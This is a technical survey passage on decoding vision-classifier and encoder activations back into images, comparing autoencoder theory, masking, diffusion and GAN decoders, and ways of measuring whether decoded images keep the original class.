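Balestriero and LeCun also tracked autoencoders during training by projecting their reconstructions onto the principal components of the data. The autoencoders learned to reconstruct the top components first and the bottom ones much later, whether the networks were convolutional or fully connected. This happens because, as in the two-number example, plain gradient descent shrinks the error along each direction at a rate proportional to the variance along it. In natural images, the variance falls roughly exponentially from one component to the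 next, and the rate falls with it.

Balestriero and LeCun prove that their linear analysis describes a nonlinear autoencoder with a sufficiently powerful encoder at the very start of training. If the decoder is linear, the analysis holds throughout training. *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders* (Refinetti and Goldt, 2022) provides independent support. It derives equations for the training of nonlinear autoencoders with few layers, which show that the network learns the leading components one after another. The equations also accurately describe networks trained on CIFAR-10. Neither analysis covers a deep decoder late in training, so the evidence for that case is the order of learning observed in Balestriero and LeCun's experiments.

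Pixel error is a poor guide to class information even at the end of training. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of ResNet34-based autoencoders on ten classes of ImageNet photographs. They trained one autoencoder in each pair only to reconstruct images. In the other, a linear classifier received the same code as the decoder, and its classification loss also helped train the encoder. Both autoencoders in a pair reached the same reconstruction error on training and test images, but their classification accuracies could be as far apart as about 50 and almost 90 per cent.

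Storing the extra class information therefore added almost no pixel error, at least when the code was large enough to hold it along with the high-variance content. However, these accuracies are for classifiers that read the code. The experiments did not measure how a classifier responded to the decoded images, so the better encoder may have stored class information that its decoder never reproduced in them.

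### Why masking can help and uniform noise cannot

Many autoencoders receive a damaged image and have to restore the original. In the linear model, the kind of damage decides whether this changes what the code keeps. Suppose Gaussian noise of variance σ² lands on every pixel value independently. Including a component of variance a in the code then lowers the reconstruction error by

$$\frac{a^2}{a+\sigma^2}.$$

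This quantity always increases with a, so the component with the higher variance remains the better choice at every noise level. The code keeps the same K directions and gives the same linear classifier as without noise. Balestriero and LeCun prove that this holds for any classification task.

The result depends on the noise being equal in all directions. With variances of 100 and 1, noise on x₁ alone would make x₂ the better choice once the noise variance exceeded 9,900, because 100²/(100 + 9,900) = 1. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which Balestriero co-authored, develops this idea. In its linear model, noise concentrated on the irrelevant features can remove them from the code entirely. If the noise is too weak or points in the wrong directions, even unlimited training data will not make up for it, whereas a classifier trained on labels recovers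 with enough data. Choosing the right noise requires knowing which features are irrelevant.

Masking hides some pixels and trains the network to fill them in. In a masked autoencoder (MAE), the hidden parts are usually square patches. The network can fill a patch only from pixels elsewhere, so masking favours patterns that extend across patches over those confined to one. Masking can therefore change the order of the components, which noise of equal strength everywhere cannot do. *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (2025) derives the optimal linear MAE and finds that the patch size and the share of hidden patches control the spatial scale of the features it learns. But features at a larger scale are not always better for recognition. When Balestriero and LeCun evaluated their formula on real data, masking improved alignment on CIFAR-100 and mostly reduced it on a set of Arabic digits, where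 alignment was already good. They note that masking raised the ImageNet accuracy of MAEs from about 50 to 74 per cent.

Bizeul and colleagues masked principal components, so that the network had to predict some components from others. With the best mask setting for each method and data set, a linear classifier on the resulting features reached 59.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 50.7 for ordinary masking, and 22.5 against 15.5 on TinyImageNet. Fine-tuning the whole network narrowed the TinyImageNet gap to 1.7 points (44.5 against 42.8), so the advantage lay mainly in how easily a classifier could use the features.

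### Predicting pixels or predicting features

The alternative is to train a network to predict or match features instead of pixels. DINO and BYOL, for instance, train a network to produce similar features for differently altered versions of one image. The linear theory of Van Assel and colleagues predicts that pixel reconstruction works better when irrelevant features are weak, and feature matching when they are strong. They tested this on ImageNet photographs with increasing levels of damage. From the mildest to the most severe level, the accuracy of a linear classifier fell on average by 25.1 per cent for an MAE, 10.5 per cent for DINO and 12.4 per cent for BYOL.

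The handwriting results fit the other half of the theory. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza used six methods to train the same encoder on the same data, then froze each trained encoder and trained a small text recognizer on its output. The recognizer misread 5.5 per cent of characters with the MAE encoder, 10.6 per cent with the best of the methods that predict features, and 19.2 per cent with the worst of the six, which matches altered versions of an image.

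Size and design also matter. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Pixio, an improved MAE trained on two billion web images. Pixio matched or beat DINOv3, a leading feature-based model, on most tests of depth estimation, 3D reconstruction and segmentation. It still did worse on ImageNet classification with a linear classifier, although the comparison is uneven because DINOv3's training data included ImageNet images and Pixio's did not deliberately include any. Fine-tuning the encoder's last block as well narrowed the gap substantially.

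In one of their smaller experiments, Yang and colleagues increased the decoder of an MAE from 8 to 32 blocks and kept the same encoder. ImageNet accuracy rose from 35.3 to 55.8 per cent for a simple classifier that compares an image with its nearest neighbours. They suspect that with a shallow decoder, the last layers of the encoder have to do part of the work of drawing fine detail. A pixel loss therefore need not produce features as poor as those in Balestriero and LeCun's autoencoders. The quality of the features depends on the masks, the data and the capacity of the decoder.

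### What applies to a decoder for a fixed classifier

All these methods train an encoder, whereas a frozen classifier's activations are fixed. In the linear model, V is then given and only Z is learned. The best Z is the least-squares regression of the image on the activation, which reproduces every direction that the activation determines linearly, including those of low variance. The claim that reconstruction learns uninformative features therefore does not apply to a decoder trained on frozen activations. It applies more directly to Wu and colleagues' DecNN, whose joint objective has the same form as the loss above but uses cross-entropy instead of squared error for the labels.

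The ordering by variance does carry over, because the error from leaving out a component is the same whatever network produced the image.

The order of learning carries over only in part. An autoencoder receives the pixels themselves, while a decoder receives activations, and their scale also affects the speed of learning. Suppose the classifier amplifies the number that decides the class, so that h = (x₁, 10x₂). With a weight on each entry, the decoder's expected error is

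$$100\,(1-w_1)^2 + (1-10w_2)^2,$$

and gradient descent with the earlier step size of 0.0025 now closes half of the remaining gap for both numbers at every step. Training a classifier tends to magnify differences between classes in its late layers, so a decoder may learn those differences sooner than their pixel variance would suggest. Amplification is no help to a decoder that can draw only one direction, since drawing x₁ still leaves the smaller pixel error.

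Masking doesn't readily solve this problem either, because it helps by changing what the encoder learns. Here the classifier is frozen, so hiding parts of the image from it would only change the activation that the decoder is supposed to show.

The accuracies of 45 and 55 per cent need the most careful interpretation. They come from new networks, each trained on one kind of filtered image and so able to learn to use whatever signal is left. A fixed classifier cannot adapt, so it may fail on an image that still contains plenty of class information. It may also keep its decision because it does not rely on the missing components.

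Ramesh and colleagues came closer to this situation by training networks on original images and testing them on filtered ones. They found that the networks rely predominantly on the high-variance end of the spectrum. A separate estimate of each band's contribution on CIFAR-10 also ranked the high-variance bands highest, although the low-variance ones were still necessary. A decoder that loses only low-variance detail may therefore change fewer decisions than the TinyImageNet accuracies suggest. However, the filtering test may understate how much networks use this detail. A network trained only on complete photographs may fail on an image of bare edges because the image looks unfamiliar, even if the network normally uses those edges. Decoded images usually keep the colours and broad shapes and lose the fine detail instead.

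## How often does a network give a decoded image the class it gave the original?

Wu and colleagues warned that a good reconstruction need not keep its label, but they report no agreement rate for DecNN. They support the warning with an argument and a few rows of pictures. In principle, the rate is simple to measure by running the original and the decoded image through the classifier and comparing its responses. However, there are several ways to compare the responses, and different ways can give different answers.

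### Four ways to compare the responses

Write c(x) for the class to which the network gives the highest probability. Over N images, label agreement is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[c(g(h_i)) = c(x_i)\bigr],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two classes match and 0 otherwise. The true label plays no part. If the network called a dress a shirt, the decoded image agrees only if the network calls it a shirt too.

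Agreement ignores how far the network's probabilities moved. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this. With p = f(x) for the original and q = f(g(h)) for the decoded image, it is

$$\sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The average divergence can be low even when many labels change, if the network gave the top two classes similar probabilities on the original images. In a network with two classes, a fall in the first class's probability from 51 to 49 per cent changes the label, but the divergence is only 0.0008. The divergence is 0.54 if the probability falls from 99 to 55 per cent, although the label stays the same. A few extreme cases can also strongly affect the average, because a term becomes very large when $q_k$ is close to zero and $p_k$ is not.

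The change in margin shows how near each image came to switching class. Let a be the original's class, and let z be the scores before the softmax. The lead of class a in any image x′ is

$$z_a(x') - \max_{k\neq a} z_k(x').$$

This lead is positive for the original image, and it becomes negative for the decoded image if the label changes. A drop from 8 to 1 keeps the label but removes most of the lead, so a slightly worse decoder might lose the label. A drop from 2 to −5 is just as large but changes the label, so the size of the drop alone doesn't show whether the label changed. Leads are also hard to compare between networks, because doubling all of a network's scores doubles every lead without changing any label.

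Re-encoding error compares activations instead of outputs. It is the squared distance between the activations of the decoded and original images, divided by ‖h‖², which also appears in Mahendran and Vedaldi's search objective. An error of zero guarantees the same class, but a nonzero error does not reliably show whether the class has changed. Suppose h = (10, 1) and the class is the sign of the second number. A decoded image with activation (10, −1) has a re-encoding error of 4 per cent and the wrong class, while one with activation (5, 1) has an error of 25 per cent and the right class. Some papers instead report cosine similarity, which measures the angle between the two activations and ignores their lengths. It has the same weakness, since it is 0.98 for the image that changes class in this example.

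### What accuracy can and cannot show

Papers more often report accuracy, the share of decoded images to which the network gives the true class. Suppose a network correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 originals and 850 of their decoded versions. Agreement could be as high as 95 per cent, if the network repeats its 100 mistakes exactly and makes 50 new ones. If it instead corrects all 100 mistakes and makes 150 new ones, 250 labels change and agreement is 75 per cent, although the two accuracies are the same as before.

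In general, if the network's accuracies on the original and decoded images are a and b, agreement lies between max(0, a + b − 1) and 1 − |a − b|. The upper limit is more useful because it means that the predicted class must have changed for at least a fraction |a − b| of the images.

### Decoders trained on pixel error

Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing pixel loss directly in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*. They decoded activations from three pretrained transformers (ViT, DeiT III and Swin), which divide an image into patches and process a vector for each. They then had each network classify the decoded versions of ImageNet validation images.

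The experiment used two kinds of decoder. The end-to-end kind follows Dosovitskiy and Brox and is trained to minimise the squared pixel error of the final image. The modular kind is a chain of smaller decoders, each trained with squared error to reproduce the activation of the stage before it. The last one produces the image.

| Activation decoded | MSE, end-to-end | MSE, modular | Accuracy, end-to-end | Accuracy, modular |
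|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, encoder output | 0.0075 | 0.0094 | 60% | 60% |
| DeiT III, encoder output | 0.0048 | 0.0112 | 67% | 67% |
| Swin, third stage | 0.0078 | 0.0078 | 49% | 66% |
| Swin, fourth (last) stage | 0.0178 | 0.0291 | 17% | 46% |

These accuracies are only indirect evidence about agreement, but they give a minimum for how many labels changed. Images decoded from each network's initial patch stage are almost identical to the originals, and the networks classified 82 to 84 per cent of them correctly. If we take those figures as the accuracy on originals, the class changed for at least 24 per cent of the images decoded from ViT, 15 per cent of those from DeiT III, and 66 per cent of those the end-to-end decoder produced from Swin's last stage. The true rates could be much higher; for ViT, agreement could be anywhere from 44 to 76 per cent.

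The ViT's encoder output has 196 patch vectors of 768 numbers each, or 150,528 numbers, as many as there are pixel values in the 224 by 224 colour image. The network still lost 24 points of accuracy, even though the encoder output was this large and the pixel error was low.

The table also shows that the decoder with lower pixel error isn't always the more accurate one. On Swin's last stage, the modular decoder had 63 per cent more pixel error than the end-to-end decoder but nearly three times the accuracy. On the third stage, their errors were equal to two digits, but their accuracies differed by 17 points. Rathjens and colleagues explain that the end-to-end decoder fills in missing information with averages over the data set, which produces grey, structureless regions, whereas the modular decoder has to produce plausible content at each intermediate stage. This explanation fits the account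 of the expected pre-image. However, the modular decoder's training compares activations at every stage but the last, so its better accuracy can't be attributed to pixel loss. For ViT and DeiT III, the modular decoder didn't improve accuracy.

As with filtered photographs, the network may lose some accuracy because the decoded images look different from its training images, not because they lack class information. Distinguishing between these causes requires training a new classifier on the decoded images.

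### Searching for matching activations

Mahendran and Vedaldi measured label agreement directly and called it "classification consistency". They wanted to know whether they could trust the decoded images when the re-encoding error was 10 or 20 per cent. Their search matches activations rather than pixels, so the result is useful for comparison but does not test pixel loss.

They inverted every layer of AlexNet with four values of the weight C: 1, 20, 100 and 300. A larger C puts more emphasis on matching the activation and less on looking natural. With a sufficiently large C, the re-encoding error, averaged over 100 ImageNet validation images, stayed between 10 and 20 per cent even for the deepest layers. Class agreement also depended on C. Shallow layers needed a large C to keep the original label, while deep layers kept it with a much smaller one. For their visualisations they therefore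 lowered C in steps, from 300 in the early layers to 1 in the fully connected ones. They report agreement above 80 per cent "in most cases" when C is suited to the layer.

So even a method that works directly on the activation can change up to a fifth of the labels. This estimate is rough. If the agreement rates come from the same 100 images as the errors, a rate of 80 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 8 points either way. The starting noise also matters, at least for deep layers. Across 24 random starts, the re-encoding errors varied little except at C = 1, the setting used for the deepest layers. Images decoded from these layers could keep their label and still look odd.

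### Diffusion decoders

*FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) contains the largest direct measurement. Its decoder uses a frozen, pretrained diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Attached to this model is a trainable copy of some of its blocks, which receives the classifier's last feature map before pooling. The training loss is only the error in predicting the added noise, with no term for the classifier's prediction or for re-encoding.

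They decoded ten validation images from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes for three classifiers: the older convolutional network ResNet50, the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt, and the transformer SwinV2. In a second version, they first averaged the feature map over all positions, which discards the image's layout. The last column below gives the share of decoded images for which the network ranked the original's class among its five most probable.

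| Classifier and input to the decoder | Cosine similarity | Label agreement | Original class in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, full map | 0.40 | 63% | 87% |
| ConvNeXt, full map | 0.61 | 76% | 94% |
| SwinV2, full map | 0.57 | 81% | 95% |
| ResNet50, averaged | 0.09 | 22% | 47% |
| ConvNeXt, averaged | 0.18 | 18% | 42% |
| SwinV2, averaged | 0.14 | 23% | 47% |

With 10,000 images per row, sampling error is about one percentage point. Most of the changed labels in the first three rows seem to be near misses, since the original class usually stays in the top five. Cosine similarity is a poor guide to which networks have higher agreement. Among the averaged versions, ConvNeXt has the highest similarity but the lowest agreement.

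If a decoder sampled exactly from the images that share a feature map, the network would give every decoded image the same class as the original. This also holds for ResNet50's averaged map, because the final layer receives nothing else. The classes matched for only 22 per cent of images decoded from that map, so the shortfall must come from the decoder, including the image generator it relies on.

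Neukirch and colleagues also gave the underlying diffusion model a text prompt naming the class, with no features. ResNet50 put 68 per cent of the resulting images in the intended class, and SwinV2 put 72 per cent. The diffusion model thus often produces images that a classifier labels differently from the prompt, which probably explains some of the disagreement on decoded images too. Replacing the decoder's small convolutional network, which prepares SwinV2's feature map, with an attention-based one cut agreement from 81 to 55 per cent. The classifier and its activations were the same in both cases, so an agreement rate reflects the particular decoder as much as the network.

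Each classifier was also run on images decoded from the others' features. ResNet50's prediction matched its prediction for the original on 77 per cent of the images decoded from SwinV2's features, but on only 63 per cent of those decoded from its own. An image that is more faithful overall can therefore produce higher agreement than one decoded from the classifier's own features.

Comparing SwinV2's 81 per cent with the 17 per cent for pixel-trained decodings of Swin's last stage cannot isolate the effect of the loss. The first figure measures agreement and the second measures accuracy, the networks are different versions, and the diffusion decoder starts with a pretrained image generator. The difference is still in the direction one would expect if sampling preserves classes better than averaging.

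### Agreement by construction

A network can also be designed so that a matching image is always available. Ehrlich, Arad and colleagues (2026), in *Surjective Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks*, split the input of each block into two parts, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and compute

$$y = x_0 \odot s(x_1) + t(x_1).$$

Here s and t are learned networks, s is always positive, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. To go backwards from y, a further network r guesses the discarded part, $\hat{x}_1 = r(y)$, and the other part follows:

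$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{y - t(\hat{x}_1)}{s(\hat{x}_1)}.$$

Putting $\hat{x}_0$ and $\hat{x}_1$ into the first equation returns exactly y, however bad the guess was, so apart from rounding, the re-encoding error is zero and label agreement is 100 per cent. This guarantees only that the activation matches, so the image may still differ greatly from the original.

Existing classifiers do not have this structure, so Ehrlich and colleagues train a network that does to imitate the classifier. They then use this network to steer a diffusion model towards an image with the desired class scores. They note that the guarantee covers only the imitating network, not the classifier. The steering can also be partial. At a strength of 0.5, each correction closes only half of the gap between the imitating network's scores and the desired ones. Agreement with the real classifier therefore still has to be measured.

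One of their targets is a list of 40 yes-or-no attributes of a face, and high agreement on such a list can be misleading. If only 5 per cent of the faces have a hat, a decoder that never draws hats still agrees with the original on that attribute 95 per cent of the time. Averaging over attributes can also hide how many images change on at least one of them. If each attribute agrees in 98 per cent of images and errors are independent, all 40 agree in only 45 per cent of images.

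### When a paper compares only activations

Label agreement is still an uncommon measure, and work on general image encoders usually reports a distance between activations. In *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025) directly minimize re-encoding error. At each step of a pretrained diffusion model, they estimate the finished image, pass it through the network under study, and adjust the next step to bring the image's activation closer to the target. They tested this on CLIP's image encoder and on ResNet-50 with 200 photographs. For each photograph, they score the generated image with the smallest distance at any point in the run, which gives a lower error than scoring the final image.

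They also criticise decoders that merely receive the activation as an input, because nothing in the procedure checks whether the generated image reproduces that activation. In their comparison on ResNet-50, an earlier trained diffusion decoder produced plausible images whose activations were far from the targets. They also had human judges look at the results of their own method, and in one case the judges found that the decoded room lacked the rocking chair, one of the main objects in the photograph.

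Allakhverdov and colleagues score the images from their pixel-trained decoders with the same two models, CLIP and SigLIP2, whichever encoder supplied the activation. This puts all encoders on one scale, but the scores are not quite re-encoding errors because they do not measure how the encoder under study would respond to its own decoded images. The researchers describe the remaining errors as small, localised distortions and advise checking that these are acceptable before using the method for a particular task.

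Measuring label agreement for encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP requires a list of classes, usually written as captions. The result can depend on which classes are listed. A blurred image of a terrier may still be closer to "a dog" than to "a car", but match the caption for a different breed.

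## Is the missing content absent from the activations, or dropped by the decoder?

In the earlier example, an image consists of two numbers, x₁ with variance 100 and x₂ with variance 1. A decoder that can render only one direction turns the activation (x₁, x₂) into the image (x₁, 0). A perfect decoder produces the same image if the classifier has discarded x₂ and its activation is x₁ alone. The decoded image therefore doesn't show whether the classifier or the decoder dropped x₂.

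The squared error splits, as shown earlier, into one term for each cause. E‖x − E[x | h]‖² measures how much of the image x the activation h leaves undetermined, and E‖g(h) − E[x | h]‖² measures how far the decoder's output is from that of the ideal decoder. An experimenter observes only their sum, so separating them requires changing the encoder or the decoder while holding the other fixed, or examining h without a decoder.

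### Training the encoder as well

In Dosovitskiy and Brox's AlexNet experiments, the reconstruction error roughly doubles between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. The fully connected layer may discard content, or its activations may be harder to decode because the decoder has to rebuild the image's layout from a plain list of 4,096 numbers.

Dosovitskiy and Brox kept the same architecture but trained AlexNet's weights along with the decoder's, which turned the two networks into an autoencoder. The autoencoder reproduced the image almost perfectly from the last convolutional layer. Its images from the fully connected layers were blurry, but much less blurry than those decoded from the fixed AlexNet. The same decoder design can therefore produce much better images from a code of the same size. Dosovitskiy and Brox take the gap between the autoencoder's reconstruction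 error and the fixed AlexNet's as an estimate of the image information that AlexNet lost because it was trained for classification.

This estimate can be too high, because a trainable encoder can also rearrange information into a form that is easier to decode. Suppose a classifier keeps all the information in x₂ but shrinks its scale, so that h = (x₁, 0.01x₂). Gradient descent with the earlier step size of 0.0025 then needs about 1.4 million steps to bring x₂ to half strength in the image, compared with 138 for h = (x₁, x₂). An autoencoder could avoid this delay by enlarging x₂ in its code. Adam would again help, but a classifier may also scramble information in ways that no optimiser easily undoes.

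AlexNet's code differs in form from an autoencoder's. When Dosovitskiy and Brox set all the non-zero entries of the first fully connected layer to one common value, the decoded image hardly changed, so almost all the image information lay in which entries were non-zero. The autoencoder's codes were very sensitive to such changes.

### ClaDec and its reference autoencoder

Schneider and Vlachos built the comparison into their explanation method, ClaDec ("classifier-decoder"). It pairs the decoder for a frozen classifier with the reference autoencoder described earlier. A user sees the original next to both decoded images, and should attribute a distortion to the classifier only if the distortion is absent from the reference autoencoder's image.

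They then train two evaluation classifiers, new networks with the classifier's architecture. One is trained on the images decoded from the classifier and the other on the reference images. The table gives their accuracy on CIFAR-100 for ResNet-10, a small convolutional network, averaged over five runs.

| Layer decoded | Pixel loss, ClaDec | Pixel loss, reference | New classifier's accuracy, ClaDec | New classifier's accuracy, reference |
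|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.185 | 0.071 | 38.9% | 50.8% |
| Second to last | 0.057 | 0.002 | 60.2% | 53.2% |
| Third to last | 0.014 | 0.001 | 60.1% | 58.3% |
| Fourth to last | 0.015 | 0.002 | 60.7% | 59.2% |
| Fifth to last | 0.003 | 0.005 | 60.4% | 60.5% |

At the second-to-last layer, ClaDec's images have about 28 times the pixel loss of the reference images, but a classifier trained on ClaDec's images is 7 points more accurate. Schneider and Vlachos conclude that the activations ClaDec decodes hold less information about the image overall but more of what matters for the class.

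Unlike the reference autoencoder, the classifier behind ClaDec was trained with labels. Decoding cannot add class information to an image, but a classifier that has already grouped similar images together may make the class easier to learn from 50,000 training examples. The higher accuracy may partly reflect this advantage, so it does not necessarily mean that the reference images lack the information.

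At the last layer the order reverses, and the original classifier is more accurate than a new network trained on the decoded images. This layer has only 100 numbers, one score per class, and the images decoded from it are blurry or show a typical member of the class. The classifier picks the class with the largest score, and Schneider and Vlachos report that it is right for more than 45 per cent of test images. The new network reached 38.9 per cent, and only 31 per cent for their other architecture, VGG-11, so the differences are at least 6 and 14 points. Some class information in the activation therefore did not reach the images in a usable form.

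Overfitting may explain part of the difference. The classifier has fitted its training images, so its scores probably indicate the true class much more clearly for those images than for test images. An evaluation classifier trained on pictures decoded from clear scores may then do badly on pictures decoded from ambiguous ones.

The reversal is not stable either. On MNIST's handwritten digits, ClaDec scored 99.5 per cent and the reference 98.3 for ResNet-10's last layer. On Fashion-MNIST, the reference scored slightly higher with VGG-11 (91.7 against 90.5), but ClaDec scored higher with a smaller VGG network in Schneider and Vlachos's earlier conference paper (89 against 83).

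In another experiment, they deliberately removed information by training decoders on small groups of neurons from the last convolutional layer. With 2 per cent of the neurons, some items were decoded as faint overlays of several classes, such as a sneaker on top of trousers. An average over images of several classes would look like this, so an overlay is a fairly good sign that the decoder's input does not determine the class. Ordinary blur is weaker evidence, since a poorly trained decoder also produces it.

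### How much does classification training remove?

Schneider and Vlachos also varied how long they trained the classifier before freezing it. They used a VGG network with ten classes, and the losses are on a different scale from those above.

| Training epochs | Classifier's accuracy | Pixel loss of decoded images | New classifier's accuracy on decoded images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 5.45 | 85.0% |
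| 1 | 50.6% | 6.42 | 88.0% |
| 4 | 88.5% | 6.61 | 89.3% |
| 16 | 90.2% | 6.23 | 89.6% |
| 64 | 90.4% | 6.08 | 89.5% |

An untrained network, with random weights, gives the lowest pixel loss but the least useful images. Schneider and Vlachos explain this with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which random projections roughly preserve the distances between points. Different images therefore keep distinct activations, which a decoder can learn to tell apart. Training on labels loses some of this distinctness but adds class information. They think the partial recovery after the fourth epoch occurs because the early encodings are noisy.

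The table also affects how to read Dosovitskiy and Brox's estimate. The reference autoencoder's loss stayed at about 3.3, so the gap between the fixed and trainable encoders was 2.1 at epoch 0, before any classification training, and 2.7 after 64 epochs. In this network, roughly three quarters of the final gap arose because the encoder had not been trained for reconstruction, and the rest appeared during classification training. AlexNet may differ, but showing what classification training discarded requires a comparison with an untrained network as well as an autoencoder.

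### A new classifier is not the old one

The untrained network classifies at chance level, yet a new classifier reached 85 per cent accuracy on images decoded from its activations. As with the filtered photographs, a new classifier's accuracy does not show how the original network would respond to these images or whether it used their content.

A trained network's results can differ just as widely from the new classifier's. For the decoder trained on pixel error alone, Schneider and Vlachos report a cross-entropy of 4.4 for the original VGG network on the decoded Fashion-MNIST images, which is worse than the 2.3 that assigning equal probability to all ten classes would give. A new classifier trained on the same kind of images was 88 per cent accurate. The loss columns in their table do not add up to the stated totals, so the 4.4 figure is uncertain. If it is roughly right, the images kept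 most of the class information, but in a form that the original network classified poorly.

Content can also be present in the activations without affecting the decision. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) studies classifiers built entirely from invertible layers, so the full output F(x) determines the image exactly. Some of the output numbers serve as class scores, and the classifier ignores the others when it chooses a class. One can take the scores $z_s$ from one image and the remaining numbers $\tilde{z}_n$ from another, and run the network backwards:

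$$x_{\text{met}} = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde{z}_n).$$

The network gives this composite image exactly the same class scores as the first image, even though all the other output values come from the second. The method showed that competitive classifiers can be insensitive to striking changes in an image. The full output of such a network retains all the information in the image, so an exact decoding shows much that did not affect the classification.

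### The same activations with a stronger decoder

The complementary experiment keeps the activations and improves the decoder. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) decodes an ImageNet classifier's logits, the 1,000 class scores before the softmax, into 64-by-64-pixel images. The decoder is adapted from BigGAN, a network that generates images of a requested class. It receives the logit vector z instead of the class, along with 120 random numbers that can vary anything in the image that z doesn't determine.

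The training uses no pixel loss. A second network, the discriminator, scores each image $\bar{x}$ by

$$D(\bar{x}, z) = (w_1 + W_2 z)^\top\,\Psi(\bar{x}),$$

where Ψ computes a list of image features and all the weights are learned. The part with w₁ judges whether the image looks real, and the part with W₂z judges whether it fits the logits. The discriminator learns to score real images high and generated ones low, while the generator learns to raise the scores of its own images.

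The decoded images preserve colour, texture and much of the detail of objects and backgrounds, but often get the exact positions, the number of objects or the left-right orientation wrong. Teterwak and colleagues attribute earlier failures to "less powerful inversion machinery" rather than a lack of information in the logits. They retrained the decoder that Dosovitskiy and Brox published in 2016, a successor to the pixel-trained one, on logits from the same classifier they used for their own decoder, a ResNet-152 trained to resist adversarial examples (a "robust" network). Four people compared the results for 64 images and chose the new decoder's image as closer to the original 87.5 per cent of the time. Because both decoders received the same logits, the activation cannot explain the difference.

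Teterwak and colleagues also computed LPIPS, an automatic measure of perceptual distance, and the older decoder scored slightly better (0.309 against 0.314, where lower is better). They suspect this is because the older decoder was trained on a very similar measure.

A generator can also invent plausible detail, so some of the content in a better picture may not have come from the logits. Some evidence suggests that it did. The decoder trained on the robust network's logits for ImageNet photographs could also reconstruct handwritten digits and items of clothing without retraining, although it had never learned what such images look like. Drawing new random numbers for the same logits mostly changed only pose, size and position.

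With the same decoder design for each classifier, people preferred the images from the robust network to those from a standard ResNet-152 in 76.5 per cent of cases, which suggests that the robust network's logits hold more visual detail. The standard ResNet beat Inception-V3 by only 52.7 to 47.3 per cent, a difference well within chance for 256 judgments.

Misclassified ImageNet photographs were reconstructed as faithfully as correctly classified ones, so a wrong classification need not produce a picture of the wrong class. Teterwak and colleagues infer that the network's errors come from badly placed decision boundaries, not from activations that depict the wrong object. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, by contrast, the sandal was reconstructed as a sneaker. Both results can be correct, because the Fashion-MNIST networks had only ten classes and much smaller images.

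These images are detailed but often lose the class. In a test with 500 images from 50 classes, the robust network gave the decoded image the same class as the original for 54 per cent of the photographs it had classified correctly and 35 per cent of the others. The standard network's figures were 49.3 and 29.9 per cent. The largest logit indicates the class, so whenever the two classes differed, the decoder had received the original's class but failed to render it in a way the network recognised.

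### Reading the activation with a probe

A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that researchers train to predict some property directly from h. It avoids the decoder altogether. Because g(h) depends on the original image only through h, it cannot contain more information about any property Y of that image:

$$I(Y; g(h)) \le I(Y; h),$$

where I is the mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If a probe can predict the class from h and even a well-trained classifier cannot predict it from the decoded images, the decoder lost it.

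No trained probe is needed to show that h contains the information behind the network's predicted class, because the remaining layers already compute that class from h. Every changed label reported so far therefore arose in the decoding, regardless of which layer was decoded.

The problem may still be the reconstruction loss rather than the decoder's size or training. In the example where the mark is on the left or the right, even the ideal decoder for MSE dropped the class information, so a larger decoder would not help.

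Dosovitskiy and Brox found that a pixel-trained decoder may rely little on the activations that determine the class. They decoded AlexNet's last layer after setting either the five largest of its 1,000 entries or all the others to zero. Image quality depended mostly on the 995 smaller entries, although the largest entry alone determines the predicted class. The small scores for hundreds of other classes apparently carry more information about colour and layout, which account for most of the pixel error.

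Features other than the predicted class do need a probe. For example, a man's hat fades in the later decodings of Wu and colleagues. One could train a probe to detect hats from each layer's activations, using correct labels. The table shows how to interpret the possible outcomes for such a feature.

| Probe on h | New classifier on decoded images | Original network on decoded images | Likely explanation |
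|---|---|---|---|
| succeeds | succeeds | fails | The image contains the feature in a form that the network does not respond to |
| succeeds | fails | fails | The decoder lost the feature |
| fails | fails | fails | The activation lacks the feature, or holds it in a form that the probe cannot read |
| fails | succeeds | either | The probe is too weak |

A linear probe can easily miss a feature that a deeper network could read from the same activations, so a probe's failure is weaker evidence than its success. Even when a probe detects a feature, the network may not use it. If a probe did find the hat in a late layer, that would mean the network labelled the man as hatless even though its activations encoded the hat.

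### Changing the activations

The same ambiguity arises with frozen vision encoders. Allakhverdov and colleagues write that reconstructions may be imperfect because the encoder is not invertible, or because the decoder, trained on a limited set of photographs, handles unfamiliar activations badly. They use one decoder design for every encoder and argue that the remaining artefacts affect all the reconstructions equally. This is plausible for SigLIP and SigLIP2, which share an architecture, but less so for CLIP and the segmentation model SAM, whose activations cover 196 and 4,096 image positions respectively. Allakhverdov and colleagues also rescale the activation at each position to length one to suppress outliers, so the decoder never receives any information the encoder stored in the original lengths.

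One experiment edited the activations to test whether the colours in decoded images come from the activations or are filled in by the decoder. Researchers swapped red and blue in 1,024 photographs and computed an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) that maps each original activation as closely as possible to its colour-swapped counterpart. When they applied this matrix to the activations of new photographs, the decoder produced images with red and blue swapped. A decoder that only filled in typical colours from the shapes of objects would have kept skies blue, so the colours must come from the activations.

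Neukirch and colleagues use a similar idea to find what part of an activation controls. They reduce one component of a feature map to a quarter of its strength, decode the original and altered maps from the same random starting noise, and take the median difference over five pairs. In photographs of the indigo bunting, a small blue bird, three components of ConvNeXt's feature map mainly affected the sky, the bird's head and breast, and the branches.

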